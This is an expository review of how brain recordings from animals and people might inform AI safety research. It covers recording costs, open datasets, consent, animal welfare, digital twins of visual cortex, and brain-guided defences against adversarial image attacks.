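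People in an fMRI scanner can read, listen to stories, play simple games, judge moral dilemmas and report what they were thinking. They must lie still in a loud, narrow tube and usually answer with buttons because speaking moves the head. People with certain metal implants or severe claustrophobia can't take part. EEG participants can sit at a desk, although jaw and face movements produce voltages that interfere with the signal.

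EEG also works better on some people than on others. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues point out in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) that caps fit some hairstyles badly, which lengthens the set-up, weakens the signal or excludes people. Academic EEG and fMRI studies also draw heavily on people from Western, educated and rich societies. This may matter little for the early stages of vision, but it matters far more for moral judgement, where a model trained on such data could reflect the values of the people who tend to volunteer.

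Epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes can do many of the same tasks, but there are few of them, they are ill, and they often take medication that affects the brain.

Online participants can do almost any task that can be done on a screen, including talking to an AI system or comparing its answers, and a researcher can recruit hundreds of them in a day. But the researcher doesn't control the room and can't easily tell whether someone is paying attention or has pasted the question into a chatbot.

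### Interventions

In animals, researchers can use optogenetics to make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then activate or silence those neurons with light. Suppose certain neurons in a mouse's visual cortex fire whenever the mouse mistakes an altered image of a dog for a cat. A recording shows only that the firing and the mistake occur together. If silencing the neurons prevents the mistake, they probably contribute to it.

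Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and they argue for more data from targeted perturbations. A perturbation might distinguish between two models that predict the same activity under ordinary conditions.

The options in healthy people are much cruder. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses magnetic pulses to disturb a patch of cortex through the skull, and each pulse affects a very large number of neurons. Otherwise, researchers can change what participants see, what they are told or how much they earn. They can then establish, for example, that a misleading argument causes people to approve a bad answer, but not which neurons were responsible.

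### The length of a session

Mineault and colleagues treat three to four hours as the limit of a single animal recording session, and they recommend developing longer-lasting implants. This limit complicates experiments in which each picture depends on the response to the last one, such as a search for the smallest alteration that fools a particular neuron. Such an experiment is hard to continue the next day because newly inserted electrodes will usually pick up different neurons.

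Human sessions are shorter. Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, compiled eight public datasets of people looking at photographs, in which the average session lasted about one to two hours. People can return for more sessions, but only four of the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection, completed all 40. Epilepsy patients, by contrast, may have electrodes recording continuously for a week, although they rest or sleep for much of that time.

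### What an hour costs

Universities charge researchers by the hour for scanners. In fiscal year 2026, an hour of human MRI costs a centre's own or federally funded researchers $580 at Baylor College of Medicine (*Pricing Sheet Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025), $625 at UMass Chan Medical School (*Service Rates*), $695 at the Martinos Center (*Core Services Fee Schedule*), $750 at the University of Pennsylvania (*Services and Rates*) and $838 at Washington University in St. Louis (2025). Outside users pay more. The Martinos Center charges outside academics $1,001, UMass Chan charges outside users up to $1,275 and Washington University charges industry $1,422.

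Large projects can get a discount. Baylor's hourly rate falls to $415 for more than 80 hours, which helps researchers who scan a few people for a long time. Stronger magnets cost more. Washington University charges federally funded researchers $998 an hour at 7 tesla (a measure of magnetic field strength) and $838 at the usual 3 tesla. Brigham and Women's Hospital's undated *BWH Research Imaging Core User Fees* lists rates from $840 to $1,335 for 7-tesla fMRI, including equipment for presenting stimuli. Prices vary even more by location. MAFIL's *price list 2026*, from an imaging laboratory in Brno in the Czech Republic, lists a rate of 4,188 crowns (roughly $200) for visiting academics.

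EEG is cheaper than MRI, but recent price data are less complete. MAFIL charges 450 crowns an hour for EEG, or about $20. Stanford University charged $53 at peak times in 2023–24. The Hoglund Brain Imaging Center's *Fee Schedule* (2019) lists $150 for an EEG hour and $600 for an MRI hour. Banville and colleagues estimate $263 for EEG from the prices of commercial services. An EEG hour seems to cost between a tenth and a quarter of an MRI hour. Much of the gap comes from the equipment. *Latent neural source recovery via transcoding of simultaneous EEG-fMRI* (2020) puts an MRI machine with its support costs at well over $3 million and an EEG system at about $50,000.

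For online work, the recruitment platform Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8. According to Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast*, its fee usually adds 33.3 per cent for academics and 42.8 per cent for companies. A participant hour at the recommended minimum therefore costs an academic $16 and a company about $17, before any tax on the fee. One MRI hour at $700 costs as much as nearly 44 participant hours at the academic rate.

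Animal recording is the hardest to price because most of the cost arises before recording starts. The Martinos Center charges internal users $80 an hour for a three-photon microscope, which can image living brain tissue. That fee doesn't cover the animals, the surgery, or the months a researcher spends on training.

| Subjects | Tasks | Usual session | Interventions | Price of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
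| Mice and monkeys | Looking, listening and trained choices | Up to 3–4 hours | Switching chosen neurons on or off | $80–115 for a microscope, with most costs extra |
| Epilepsy patients with implants | Almost anything possible in a hospital bed | Up to a week of continuous recording | Limited electrical stimulation | No standard price |
| People in a scanner | Reading, stories, games and moral judgement, lying still | 1–1.5 hours | Changes to the task, and TMS | About $600–850 for insiders in the US, $1,000–1,400 for others |
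| People wearing EEG caps | The same, sitting down | 1–2 hours | Changes to the task, and TMS | About $20–260 |
| Online participants | Anything on a screen | Minutes to an hour | Changes to the task | About $16 |

The amount of data recorded in an hour also varies widely between methods. In one of Banville and colleagues' EEG datasets, a new picture appeared every tenth of a second, while in one fMRI dataset a picture appeared every ten seconds to allow for the slow blood response. Averaged over total recording time, the rates were about 26,000 pictures an hour for the EEG dataset and 340 for the fMRI dataset. At the researchers' estimated prices, a single response costs about one cent with EEG and $2.70 with 3-tesla fMRI.

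EEG responses are cheaper than fMRI responses but much noisier. Banville and colleagues trained models to predict, from brain activity, how an image model represented the picture a person was seeing. To reach the same very low level of accuracy, they needed about 5,000 EEG responses but only 57 fMRI responses from a 7-tesla scanner. At the rate these datasets collected responses, the EEG responses would cost between $50 and $350 and the fMRI responses about $80, so a low hourly price doesn't guarantee that the same accuracy will cost less. With a budget of $131,000, they project a correlation between predicted and actual image features of 0.36 for 7-tesla fMRI and between 0.12 and 0.20 for EEG. The EEG projection is shaky because it goes far beyond the data. By their estimate, the most expensive EEG dataset in the comparison cost under $10,000.

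### How much open data exists

Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural data in three public archives (DANDI, OpenNeuro and iEEG.org) and some large separate datasets. The largest share of those hours was EEG from electrodes inside the heads of epilepsy patients.

The total is a poor guide to how much evidence there is on any particular safety question. A patient monitored around the clock for a week contributes 168 hours, slightly more than the 160 hours that the four most frequently scanned participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset together spent looking at photographs. The eight datasets that Banville and colleagues compiled contain 498 hours from 84 people, equivalent to about half a per cent of the 100,000 hours. Recordings of people doing tasks such as judging whether an AI system's answer is honest presumably make up an even smaller share.

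The inventory included about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings in animals, where one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour. The ten largest datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice with one from macaques, held over 94 per cent of the total. This is partly because the unit favours imaging. A single four-hour session recording a million mouse neurons would add four million neuron-hours, more than the entire inventory, even if the mouse only sat in the dark.

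Collections of human brain recordings have also become large. Hanley and colleagues report that developers trained BrainWave, a general-purpose model of brain signals, on over 40,000 hours of recordings from scalp and implanted electrodes, and BrainLM on 6,700 hours of fMRI. Several such models were trained on an archive at Temple University Hospital that holds seizure recordings from more than 14,000 patients. The roadmap's inventory probably includes some of this material, so the totals can't simply be added together.

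The next large increase in recordings may come from companies. Hanley and colleagues write that consumer devices already record from millions of users every day. If a million of these devices each recorded six minutes in one day, they would produce 100,000 hours, as much as the whole public inventory. Most of the data would be noisy, with no record of what the wearer was doing, and the companies would own it.

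### How fast recordings are growing

Mineault and colleagues also estimated how quickly the number of simultaneously recorded neurons is rising. They used a language model to find relevant papers, added them to existing databases and fitted a trend to recordings made after 1990. The number doubled every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, give or take 0.2 years in each case. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years, so a decade brings

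2^(10/5.2) ≈ 3.8 times as many neurons with electrodes, and 2^(10/1.6) ≈ 76 times as many with imaging.

Figures from 2025 allow a rough check on these growth rates. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrode recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand, about what a doubling time of 5.2 years predicts. Imaging in mice has grown from a few thousand neurons to about one million. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, that is a doubling roughly every two years, somewhat slower than the roadmap's estimate. The check is rough because it uses two round numbers for the largest recordings, while the roadmap's estimates come from a line fitted through many papers. Ordinary experiments also record fewer neurons than the largest ones. The 1,139 neurons per session that Chang and colleagues reported in 2026 required two of the newest probes.

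Mineault and colleagues predict that electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace by 2035 and that imaging will reach 10 million. A mouse's cortex has about 10 million neurons, so growth in mice will have to slow at around that point. They expect better signal quality to become more important than recording more neurons. One possible improvement is voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage instead of its calcium and can show single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues say it has progressed from recording hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands. They add that no method has yet recorded over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike.

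### Many people briefly, or a few people for a long time

With 160 hours of scanner time, researchers could scan 960 people for ten minutes each or four people for 40 hours each. Mineault and colleagues call the first design broad and the second intensive. UK Biobank, a large British health study, is broad, so it suits questions about how brains vary with age, illness or upbringing, but a few minutes of data are too little to build a good encoding model of any one person.

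The Natural Scenes Dataset and Courtois NeuroMod both scanned a few people for many hours each. The NeuroMod volunteers watch films and play video games in the scanner. The four people who finished the Natural Scenes Dataset saw, between them, 37,000 different photographs in 120,000 presentations over 160 hours. Banville and colleagues put the cost at $131,000, but at their price of $1,093 an hour, the full 160 hours would cost about $175,000. Their figure covers only 120 hours, apparently because they counted only the pictures used for training.

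Their results favour the intensive design. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the recording time,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log(hours),

so going from 80 hours to 160 brought about the same improvement as going from 10 to 20. They saw no sign of a plateau. Adding people helped much less. In the largest EEG dataset, doubling the number of participants from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by 0.004, which was not statistically significant, and in two fMRI datasets extra participants sometimes made accuracy worse.

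Banville and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same people, so those findings don't show how well a model would work on someone new, which is where a broad sample should help most. The findings are also limited because the 48 EEG participants contributed less than an hour each. Studying a few volunteers intensively is probably reasonable for object recognition, which works similarly in most people, but it is not reasonable for moral judgement, because 40 hours with each of four people would mainly reveal those four people's moral views.

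### Consent and privacy

Training general-purpose AI models on brain recordings raises problems that earlier consent procedures didn't anticipate. Hanley and colleagues explain that the need for labels once limited how people could reuse data. Recordings labelled for seizures were useful mainly for detecting seizures, so patients could roughly foresee how their data would be used. Newer models learn from unlabelled recordings of many kinds, and developers may not choose an application until long afterwards. In one of Hanley and colleagues' examples, academics release a medical model openly and a surveillance firm turns it into a tool for monitoring employees' stress.

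AI safety research would be a new use of this kind. Someone who agreed to "future research on health and disease" hasn't clearly agreed to help train a chatbot, even if the aim is to make the chatbot safer. Hanley and colleagues warn that treating brain data as a general resource for AI training could also strengthen the incentive to collect more.

As interim safeguards, they recommend that developers check the original consent terms of old datasets and avoid those whose contributors never considered this sort of training, unless the developers get further authorisation or have a strong justification. When a model combines datasets with different terms, the strictest terms should apply by default. These rules seem sensible, but they would put some of the 100,000 open hours off limits, and nobody has worked out how many.

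Removing names doesn't fully protect people, because brain activity can be distinctive enough to identify them. A *membership inference attack* uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a particular person's data was in its training set. For instance, a headband company that trained a model on an epilepsy archive might discover that one of its customers had been a patient. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on brain-imaging models and EEG classifiers, but not yet on general-purpose brain models. Where the risk is unclear, Hanley and colleagues prefer controlled access to open release, even if that blocks some beneficial work. Intensive datasets need particular care because they contain a lot of information about each of a few people.

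### Animal welfare

Animals can't consent, so ethics committees decide whether the expected knowledge justifies the harm. Many countries ask researchers to replace animals where another method would do, use as few as possible and minimise suffering. European Union law allows experiments on monkeys only if researchers can show why no other species would be suitable.

Larger datasets can help or hurt on these criteria. An implant that records for months yields more data per animal, so researchers need fewer animals, but each one lives with the implant for longer. Sharing data and running experiments on digital twins could spare some animals, though the original recordings still require them. A committee would also have to weigh a definite harm to a monkey against the speculative benefit of a safer image classifier.

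How much an animal suffers also depends on the research question. Showing photographs to a mouse that has recovered from surgery is fairly mild. Sarma and colleagues wanted to use mammalian reward systems as a starting point for human values. Several of these systems, such as fear, rage and panic, are harder to study humanely because researchers may have to frighten, provoke or isolate an animal to observe them.

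## Recordings from animals and robust perception

Noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a chihuahua as a microwave. Recordings from animals could help prevent this if such noise has little effect on how neurons in the visual system respond, and if engineers can train a classifier to respond in the same way. There is some evidence for both. But most experiments have compared classifiers trained on brain data only with classifiers that had no defence against such noise, and in the most direct test, monkey neurons were more sensitive to it than researchers expected.

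The classifiers' mistakes may come from the features they use. Mineault and colleagues describe a distinction between robust features, which still predict the right label after an image changes somewhat, and non-robust features, which work equally well on ordinary photographs but fail after a slight change. Non-robust features are far more numerous, and training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, but evolution favoured visual systems that kept working as conditions changed. If this explanation is right, animal recordings might show which features a classifier should rely on.

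Any method based on brain data has to compete with adversarial training, currently the most successful defence. For each training image x with label y, the developer searches for the permitted change δ that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's weights w to reduce the error on the altered image:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ of loss(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Adversarial training works, but it takes a lot of computing power and does not give full protection. Mineault and colleagues report that the most robust classifiers of small photographs took about as much computing power to train as the language model GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.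 The best of the four labelled 79.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 62.3 per cent under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

### How a sensory digital twin works

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex from four connected networks:

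1. The *perspective* module uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's point of view.
2. The *modulation* module turns running speed and pupil width into a description of the mouse's state.
3. The *core* combines this information with the video and produces a large set of visual features, which all the neurons share.
4. The *readout* gives each neuron a location in the visual field and a list of weights, and predicts its activity as a weighted sum of the core's features at that location.

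The researchers trained all four together on recordings of mice watching natural videos. The training objective was a Poisson loss, which suits counts of events such as spikes. For recorded activity r and predicted activity r̂, it is

loss = Σ (r̂ − r · log r̂)

Unlike the mean squared error, the Poisson loss penalises the same error more heavily in a nearly silent neuron than in a highly active one, whose responses vary more. Wang and colleagues compared the two and found that the Poisson loss made predictions 9.6 per cent more accurate.

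No twin can predict a neuron perfectly, because the neuron responds differently each time the animal sees the same picture. Researchers therefore measure explainable variance explained, the share of the repeatable response that the twin predicts:

explained variance = 1 − (E − N) / (V − N)

V is the total variance of the responses, N is the part due to noise, and E is the mean squared error of the predictions. If V = 10, N = 6 and E = 7, four units of variance are predictable and the twin misses one of them, so it scores 75 per cent.

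Twins are useful for robustness research mainly because they are artificial networks, so researchers can calculate which tiny change to a picture would most alter a neuron's predicted response. They can't do this calculation for a living neuron. But *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) cautions that such methods are limited by how closely the twin matches the real neurons. An attack on a twin might exploit a weakness that the brain doesn't share.

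A twin's robustness may also come from somewhere other than the brain. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in macaque V4, a later visual area. The V4 twin uses a fixed core from an adversarially trained image classifier. This is a sensible way to predict the responses of V4 neurons, but if the twin resisted an attack, nobody could tell whether the resistance came from the monkey or the classifier.

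### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies and found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as the recording time t increased:

explained variance = σ(a · log t + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

They extended the curves and projected that a twin would reach 80 per cent after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. That would be considerable progress, because the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field once estimated that researchers didn't know what 85 per cent of V1 was doing.

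These are best-case projections. The studies processed their data differently, almost all used still photographs, and they generally tested twins on pictures similar to those used in training. The figure for V4 far exceeds the three to four hours of a typical session, so researchers would need electrodes that stay in place for days. Even large mouse datasets can fall well short of the 8 hours projected for mouse V1. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recording 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice, which each saw between 32,440 and 52,868 pictures at 7.5 a second, or one to two hours of viewing. Only 14,504 of the neurons responded reliably enough to include in the analysis.

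The single curve hides a large difference between the readout and the core. The readout for one neuron is a fairly short list of weights, whereas the core has to capture how the area processes images in general. If the core lacks the right features, more recording of the neuron can't make up for it. Some V1 neurons, for example, keep responding to an edge when it moves slightly, and no weighted sum of raw pixel brightnesses can reproduce that. Mineault and colleagues therefore fitted a second pair of equations:

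explained variance = R² · σ(a · log t + b · log R² + c)

R² = σ(a_core · log(t × neurons) + c_core)

R² is the highest score the core allows. For mouse V1 data that Lurz and colleagues published in 2021, the estimated slope was 1.13 for the readout (a) and 0.15 for the core (a_core).

The practical difference between those slopes is enormous. σ(x) equals 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = ln 4, or about 1.39. To move a curve from 50 to 80 per cent, the logarithm of the amount of data must therefore rise by 1.39 divided by the slope:

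- for the readout, e^(1.39/1.13) ≈ 3.4 times as much data;
- for the core, e^(1.39/0.15) ≈ 10,000 times as much.

These factors assume natural logarithms. With base-10 logarithms they would be about 17 and nearly 2 billion. Natural logarithms are almost certainly right, because the roadmap derives the same kind of curve for a simple linear model with N observations, M weights and noise variance s²:

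explained variance ≈ N / (N + M·s²) = σ(log N − log M − log s²)

The last step holds only for natural logarithms. It also gives a theoretical slope of 1, close to the fitted 1.13.

Researchers don't need to record for 10,000 times as long to improve the core, because the amount of data is the number of neurons multiplied by the recording time. They could record 100 times as many neurons for 100 times as long, using many animals. This would still be a huge undertaking. If recording 5,000 neurons for an hour produced a core with a ceiling of 50 per cent, reaching 80 per cent would take about 50 million neuron-hours, 15 times the 3.3 million that Mineault and colleagues found in open datasets. But this estimate relies on a slope from one set of mouse data, and a small error in the slope would change it greatly. With a slope of 0.3, researchers would need about 100 times as much data, rather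 than 10,000 times.

### A core that transfers between mice

Pooling data across animals makes sense only if a core learned from some mice works for others. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, covering six visual areas. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three modules to four new mice. For comparison, they trained complete models from scratch on each new mouse.

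The shared core roughly halved the recording time needed from each new mouse. The individual models needed more than 60 minutes of data to exceed a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual responses to new natural videos, while the models with the shared core needed less than 30. The advantage also held for five kinds of stimulus that neither kind of model was trained on: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. For the striped patches, the models with the shared core reached a correlation of 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video, while the individual models needed more than an hour.

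The twins also reproduced some well-known properties of individual neurons. For neurons that strongly preferred edges at a particular angle, the twin's predicted angle differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees.

This is good evidence that mice share a way of processing images and that a model can learn it. From such results, Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that two to three hours of recordings from a new animal should be enough for good models of individual visual neurons, although higher areas may need more. The mouse twin's accuracy is still limited. Its correlation of 0.65, when squared, is roughly equivalent to explaining about 42 per cent of the variance. This is well short of 80 per cent, although responses to video are harder to predict than responses to photographs.

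Good predictions for unfamiliar stimuli also don't guarantee good predictions under attack. Moving dots look nothing like natural video, but nobody designed them to exploit the model's mistakes. An attacker searches a huge number of possible changes for the one that works best, and can succeed even if the twin is accurate for nearly all the others. The obvious test is to train a network to imitate neurons on a large scale and then attack it. Mineault and colleagues didn't know of anyone who had tried this.

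### Classifiers trained with animal recordings

Researchers have more often used recordings to guide a classifier while it learns its ordinary task. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed photographs to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They used a predictive model to remove noise from the responses, then calculated how similar the responses were for millions of pairs of photographs. Finally, they trained classifiers with an extra penalty for treating the pairs differently from the mouse neurons:

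total loss = classification loss + λ · (difference from the neurons' similarities)

The number λ controls how much the neural data influence training. Mineault and colleagues list this experiment with three others that used macaques. The gains below are relative to classifiers trained without neural data.

| Recordings | Use in the classifier | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1, 5,100 photographs | Match similarities between pictures | Random noise on small greyscale photographs | 12.9–22.5% |
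| 102 neurons in macaque V1, 450 textures and noise patterns | Design a V1-like first stage | Strong attacks on ImageNet | 18.1–37.1% |
| 458 neurons in macaque V1, 24,075 photographs | Predict the neurons' responses as a second task | Distorted photographs | 9.0% |
| 188 neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex, 2,880 pictures | Match internal representations | Weak attacks on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of picture | 9.6–20.9% |

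The tests behind these apparently large gains vary in difficulty. The mouse figures are for random noise, which is much easier to withstand than an attack, although Li and colleagues also reported better resistance to attacks. In the last row, the smallest attack changed each pixel by at most 0.001 of its range, about a sixteenth of the 4/255 allowed in the ImageNet test of adversarially trained classifiers. A classifier could improve a lot against such a weak attack and still fail completely against the standard one.

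It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the information in the recordings. The usual control is to shuffle them, so that the classifier is trained to match each picture to the brain's response to a different one. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) describes such a test with recordings of about 100 V1 neurons in each anaesthetised monkey. Shuffled data improved accuracy on ordinary pictures as much as genuine data, but genuine data gave better protection against attacks. This suggests that information in the recordings improved robustness beyond the general benefit of an extra constraint.

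*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) complicates that conclusion. Its penalty resembles Li and colleagues' but uses similarities calculated from the pictures' pixels instead of neural recordings, and it also made classifiers more robust. If a simple pixel calculation can provide much of the benefit of recording from 8,000 neurons, the original experiment was valuable mainly as inspiration. A shuffled control can't be used to detect this, because shuffling destroys the pixel information along with everything else.

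The more recent *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) came closer to identifying what the brain contributes. It tested classifiers trained to match recorded activity in seven areas of the human visual system. Classifiers matched to later areas were more robust than those matched to V1, and shuffled or random signals didn't produce the same gains. One popular explanation was that brain data make a classifier rely less on fine texture and more on coarse shapes. The classifiers matched to later areas did rely more on coarse detail, but also on a middle band of detail that people need to recognise objects.

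Shao and colleagues then trained classifiers to favour either the middle band or coarse detail directly. Favouring the middle band didn't improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring coarse detail improved it only modestly, even though this changed the classifiers' preferences far more than the brain data had. The preference for coarser detail therefore looks mostly like a side effect of learning more brain-like representations. This strengthens the case that recordings contain something a simple filter doesn't, but it is still unknown what that is.

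### Copying a robust teacher

These classifiers all learned from the brain's responses to ordinary pictures, so their improvement on altered ones is slightly puzzling. Mineault and colleagues investigated this with a simulation that replaced the brain with an artificial network. They first used adversarial training to make a small "teacher" network robust, then trained "student" networks on a simple task, recognising digits represented as lists of 40 numbers. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels, while others also had to match how similar the inputs were to one another in each of the teacher's three internal layers.

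With the smallest training set, students trained only on labels were right 45 per cent of the time under attack. Matching the teacher's representations raised this to 62 per cent, and adversarial training of the student without matching raised it to 68 per cent. Matching alone thus provided about three quarters of the benefit of adversarial training, although the student had seen only the teacher's responses to unaltered inputs. The way a robust network represents ordinary pictures seems to contain a good deal of information about how to resist attacks.

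When Mineault and colleagues combined the two methods, accuracy rose by at most 1 per cent over adversarial training alone. They estimate that developers could get the same improvement by roughly doubling the computing power. This comparison helps put a price on brain data, since a laboratory could spend the same money on more computing.

The simulation idealised brain data in two respects. The researchers knew that the teacher was robust, and they could observe all of its units without noise. In a second simulation, with colour photographs, they added noise equal to 5 or 10 per cent of the size of the teacher's signals, and the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Real neurons are much noisier. For a neuron that fires ten spikes on average, with Poisson variation, the noise is √10 spikes, or 32 per cent of the signal. Researchers would have to average about 40 repeats of each picture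 to reduce it to 5 per cent. Mineault and colleagues suggest removing the noise with a digital twin instead, as Li and colleagues did, but any errors in the twin would pass into the classifier.

They conclude that the direct path from neural data to more robust networks is "rather narrow". They are more hopeful that understanding how brains form robust representations could inspire new algorithms.

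### Are the neurons robust?

The case for copying the brain assumes that its representations are more robust than those of the best artificial networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this by attacking neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects. They measured the size of a change to a picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels, written ‖δ‖. For each recording site, they estimated

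sensitivity(ε) = average over pictures of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / s

Here r is the site's response and s is how much the response normally varies from picture to picture. Dividing by s allows a fair comparison between neurons and artificial units.

Guo and colleagues had to find the most damaging change to a picture without access to the brain's wiring, so they made a model of 21 recording sites and calculated attacks on the model. They showed the monkey the original and altered pictures, used the responses to improve the model, and repeated the process over six days in sessions of about five hours. The attacks improved considerably, and for the smallest changes, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

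The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive to adversarial attacks than units in an ordinary image classifier, as one would expect if brains are more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained classifiers. The gap with adversarially trained classifiers is probably wider than measured, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model of its neurons, while those on the classifiers used full knowledge of the network.

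The changes were very small. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size √3, or 1.73. A change of size 1 was enough to affect the neurons, but people who compared altered and original pictures could tell whether they differed only 51 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. At an average size of 4, a change could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responded to its most preferred category. At size 10, the altered pictures produced an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

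Guo and colleagues offered two explanations. Primate vision may be less robust than it seems, or an unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area. In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) objected that there was no paradox, because a system that represents objects across many neurons can be robust even if the individual neurons aren't. They assumed that the monkey still recognised the altered pictures, which the experiment had not tested.

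To see how this could work, suppose 100 neurons all respond to dogs, each is equally sensitive to a different and unrelated pattern of pixels, and a later area averages their responses. An attacker who targets one neuron moves the average by only a hundredth of that neuron's change. Spreading the alteration over all 100 patterns is the most effective attack, but it still moves the average by only 1/√100, or a tenth, of the change the attacker could have caused in a single neuron. Averaging preserves the response to real dogs because all the neurons share it.

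Lonnqvist and colleagues are right that fragile neurons don't imply fragile perception. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks, so comparing single neurons with single units can't show which whole system is more robust. A classifier that imitates individual IT neurons could also inherit their fragility without whatever corrects it in the brain. Matching the pattern across many neurons is more promising, but recording only 21 sites is unlikely to capture that pattern.

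### Are people?

Mineault and colleagues write that humans and other primates are not sensitive to adversarial examples. But the works they cite for this include Guo and colleagues' experiment and a 2018 study in which Elsayed and colleagues found that altered images could mislead people who saw them only briefly.

The alterations in Elsayed and colleagues' study were large. Guo and colleagues calculate that these alterations could reach a size of 48.7, nearly five times the largest used in their own work on the monkey. They add that above a size of about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture. Elsayed and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that people are vulnerable to the faint changes that defeat ordinary classifiers. More recently, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, cited by Reznik and colleagues, found that images designed to influence adversarially trained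 networks also influence human judgements. Human robustness is probably a matter of degree, and nobody has tested human judgements with the repeated, adaptive search that Guo and colleagues ran on neurons and proposed for behaviour.

Even if the best classifiers resisted small changes to images as well as people do, they might still classify images differently. Reznik and colleagues tested this by generating 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one labelling a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The classifiers' choices matched individual people's answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority answer of other participants matched them about 86 per cent of the time.

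The first figure is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems. Whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them, so the four classifiers' average agreement with people has to be about 50 per cent. It is informative, though, that none of the four did noticeably better than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures were unusually difficult for this kind of classifier, but the gap is still substantial.

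Comparisons with monkey neurons have given mixed results on whether adversarial training makes networks more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that the representations of nine adversarially trained networks diverged from those in macaque V4 and IT. But when Guo and colleagues looked for the best starting model of their IT sites, an adversarially trained network scored best on all three of their criteria. The studies measured similarity differently, so both results could be correct. Either way, adversarial training doesn't reliably produce human-like vision. Brain data might therefore be more useful for teaching a classifier where people place the boundaries between categories than for making it resist small alterations, which adversarial training already does fairly well.

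### An experiment that could decide the matter

The most informative next experiment would record the brain's responses to adversarial pictures and test whether a defence that uses those responses outperforms the best existing one. Mineault and colleagues call for both steps but don't combine them. One possible design follows, with rough estimates based on the studies above.

The subjects would be two macaques with long-lasting electrodes in the visual areas V4 and IT. Macaques would be used instead of cheaper mice because a good test requires an animal that recognises objects much as people do. The monkeys would learn to report what they saw, so that researchers could compare these reports with the recorded neural responses. Online participants would judge the same pictures, to confirm that an altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people.

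The pictures would include ordinary photographs, photographs with random noise, and three kinds of attack: on an adversarially trained classifier, on individual neurons, and on a decoder that identifies the object from all the recorded neurons together. The decoder attack is essential because it addresses Lonnqvist and colleagues' objection. Alterations should range in size from 1 to 10. This range includes the standard ImageNet attack, since changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by 4/255 gives a total size of about 6.

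Fitting a twin of V4 would take about 26 hours by the roadmap's projection, and IT would probably need more. Guo and colleagues spent about 30 hours refining their attacks. A reasonable plan would be 60 hours per animal, or twelve five-hour sessions, split equally between ordinary pictures and attacks that adapt to the neurons' responses.

Researchers would then train five versions of the same classifier with equal computing power:

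- adversarial training alone;
- adversarial training plus the neurons' responses to ordinary pictures;
- adversarial training plus their responses to ordinary and adversarial pictures;
- adversarial training plus the same responses, shuffled between pictures;
- adversarial training plus similarities calculated from pixels.

Each version would face the strongest available attacks, including new ones designed to defeat it. The test set would have to be large, because the roadmap's simulation suggests a gain of at most 1 percentage point. The 62.3 per cent accuracy that Reznik and colleagues list comes from 1,000 photographs, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a test of that size could easily miss the gain. With the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's full validation set, the standard error would be about 0.2 points.

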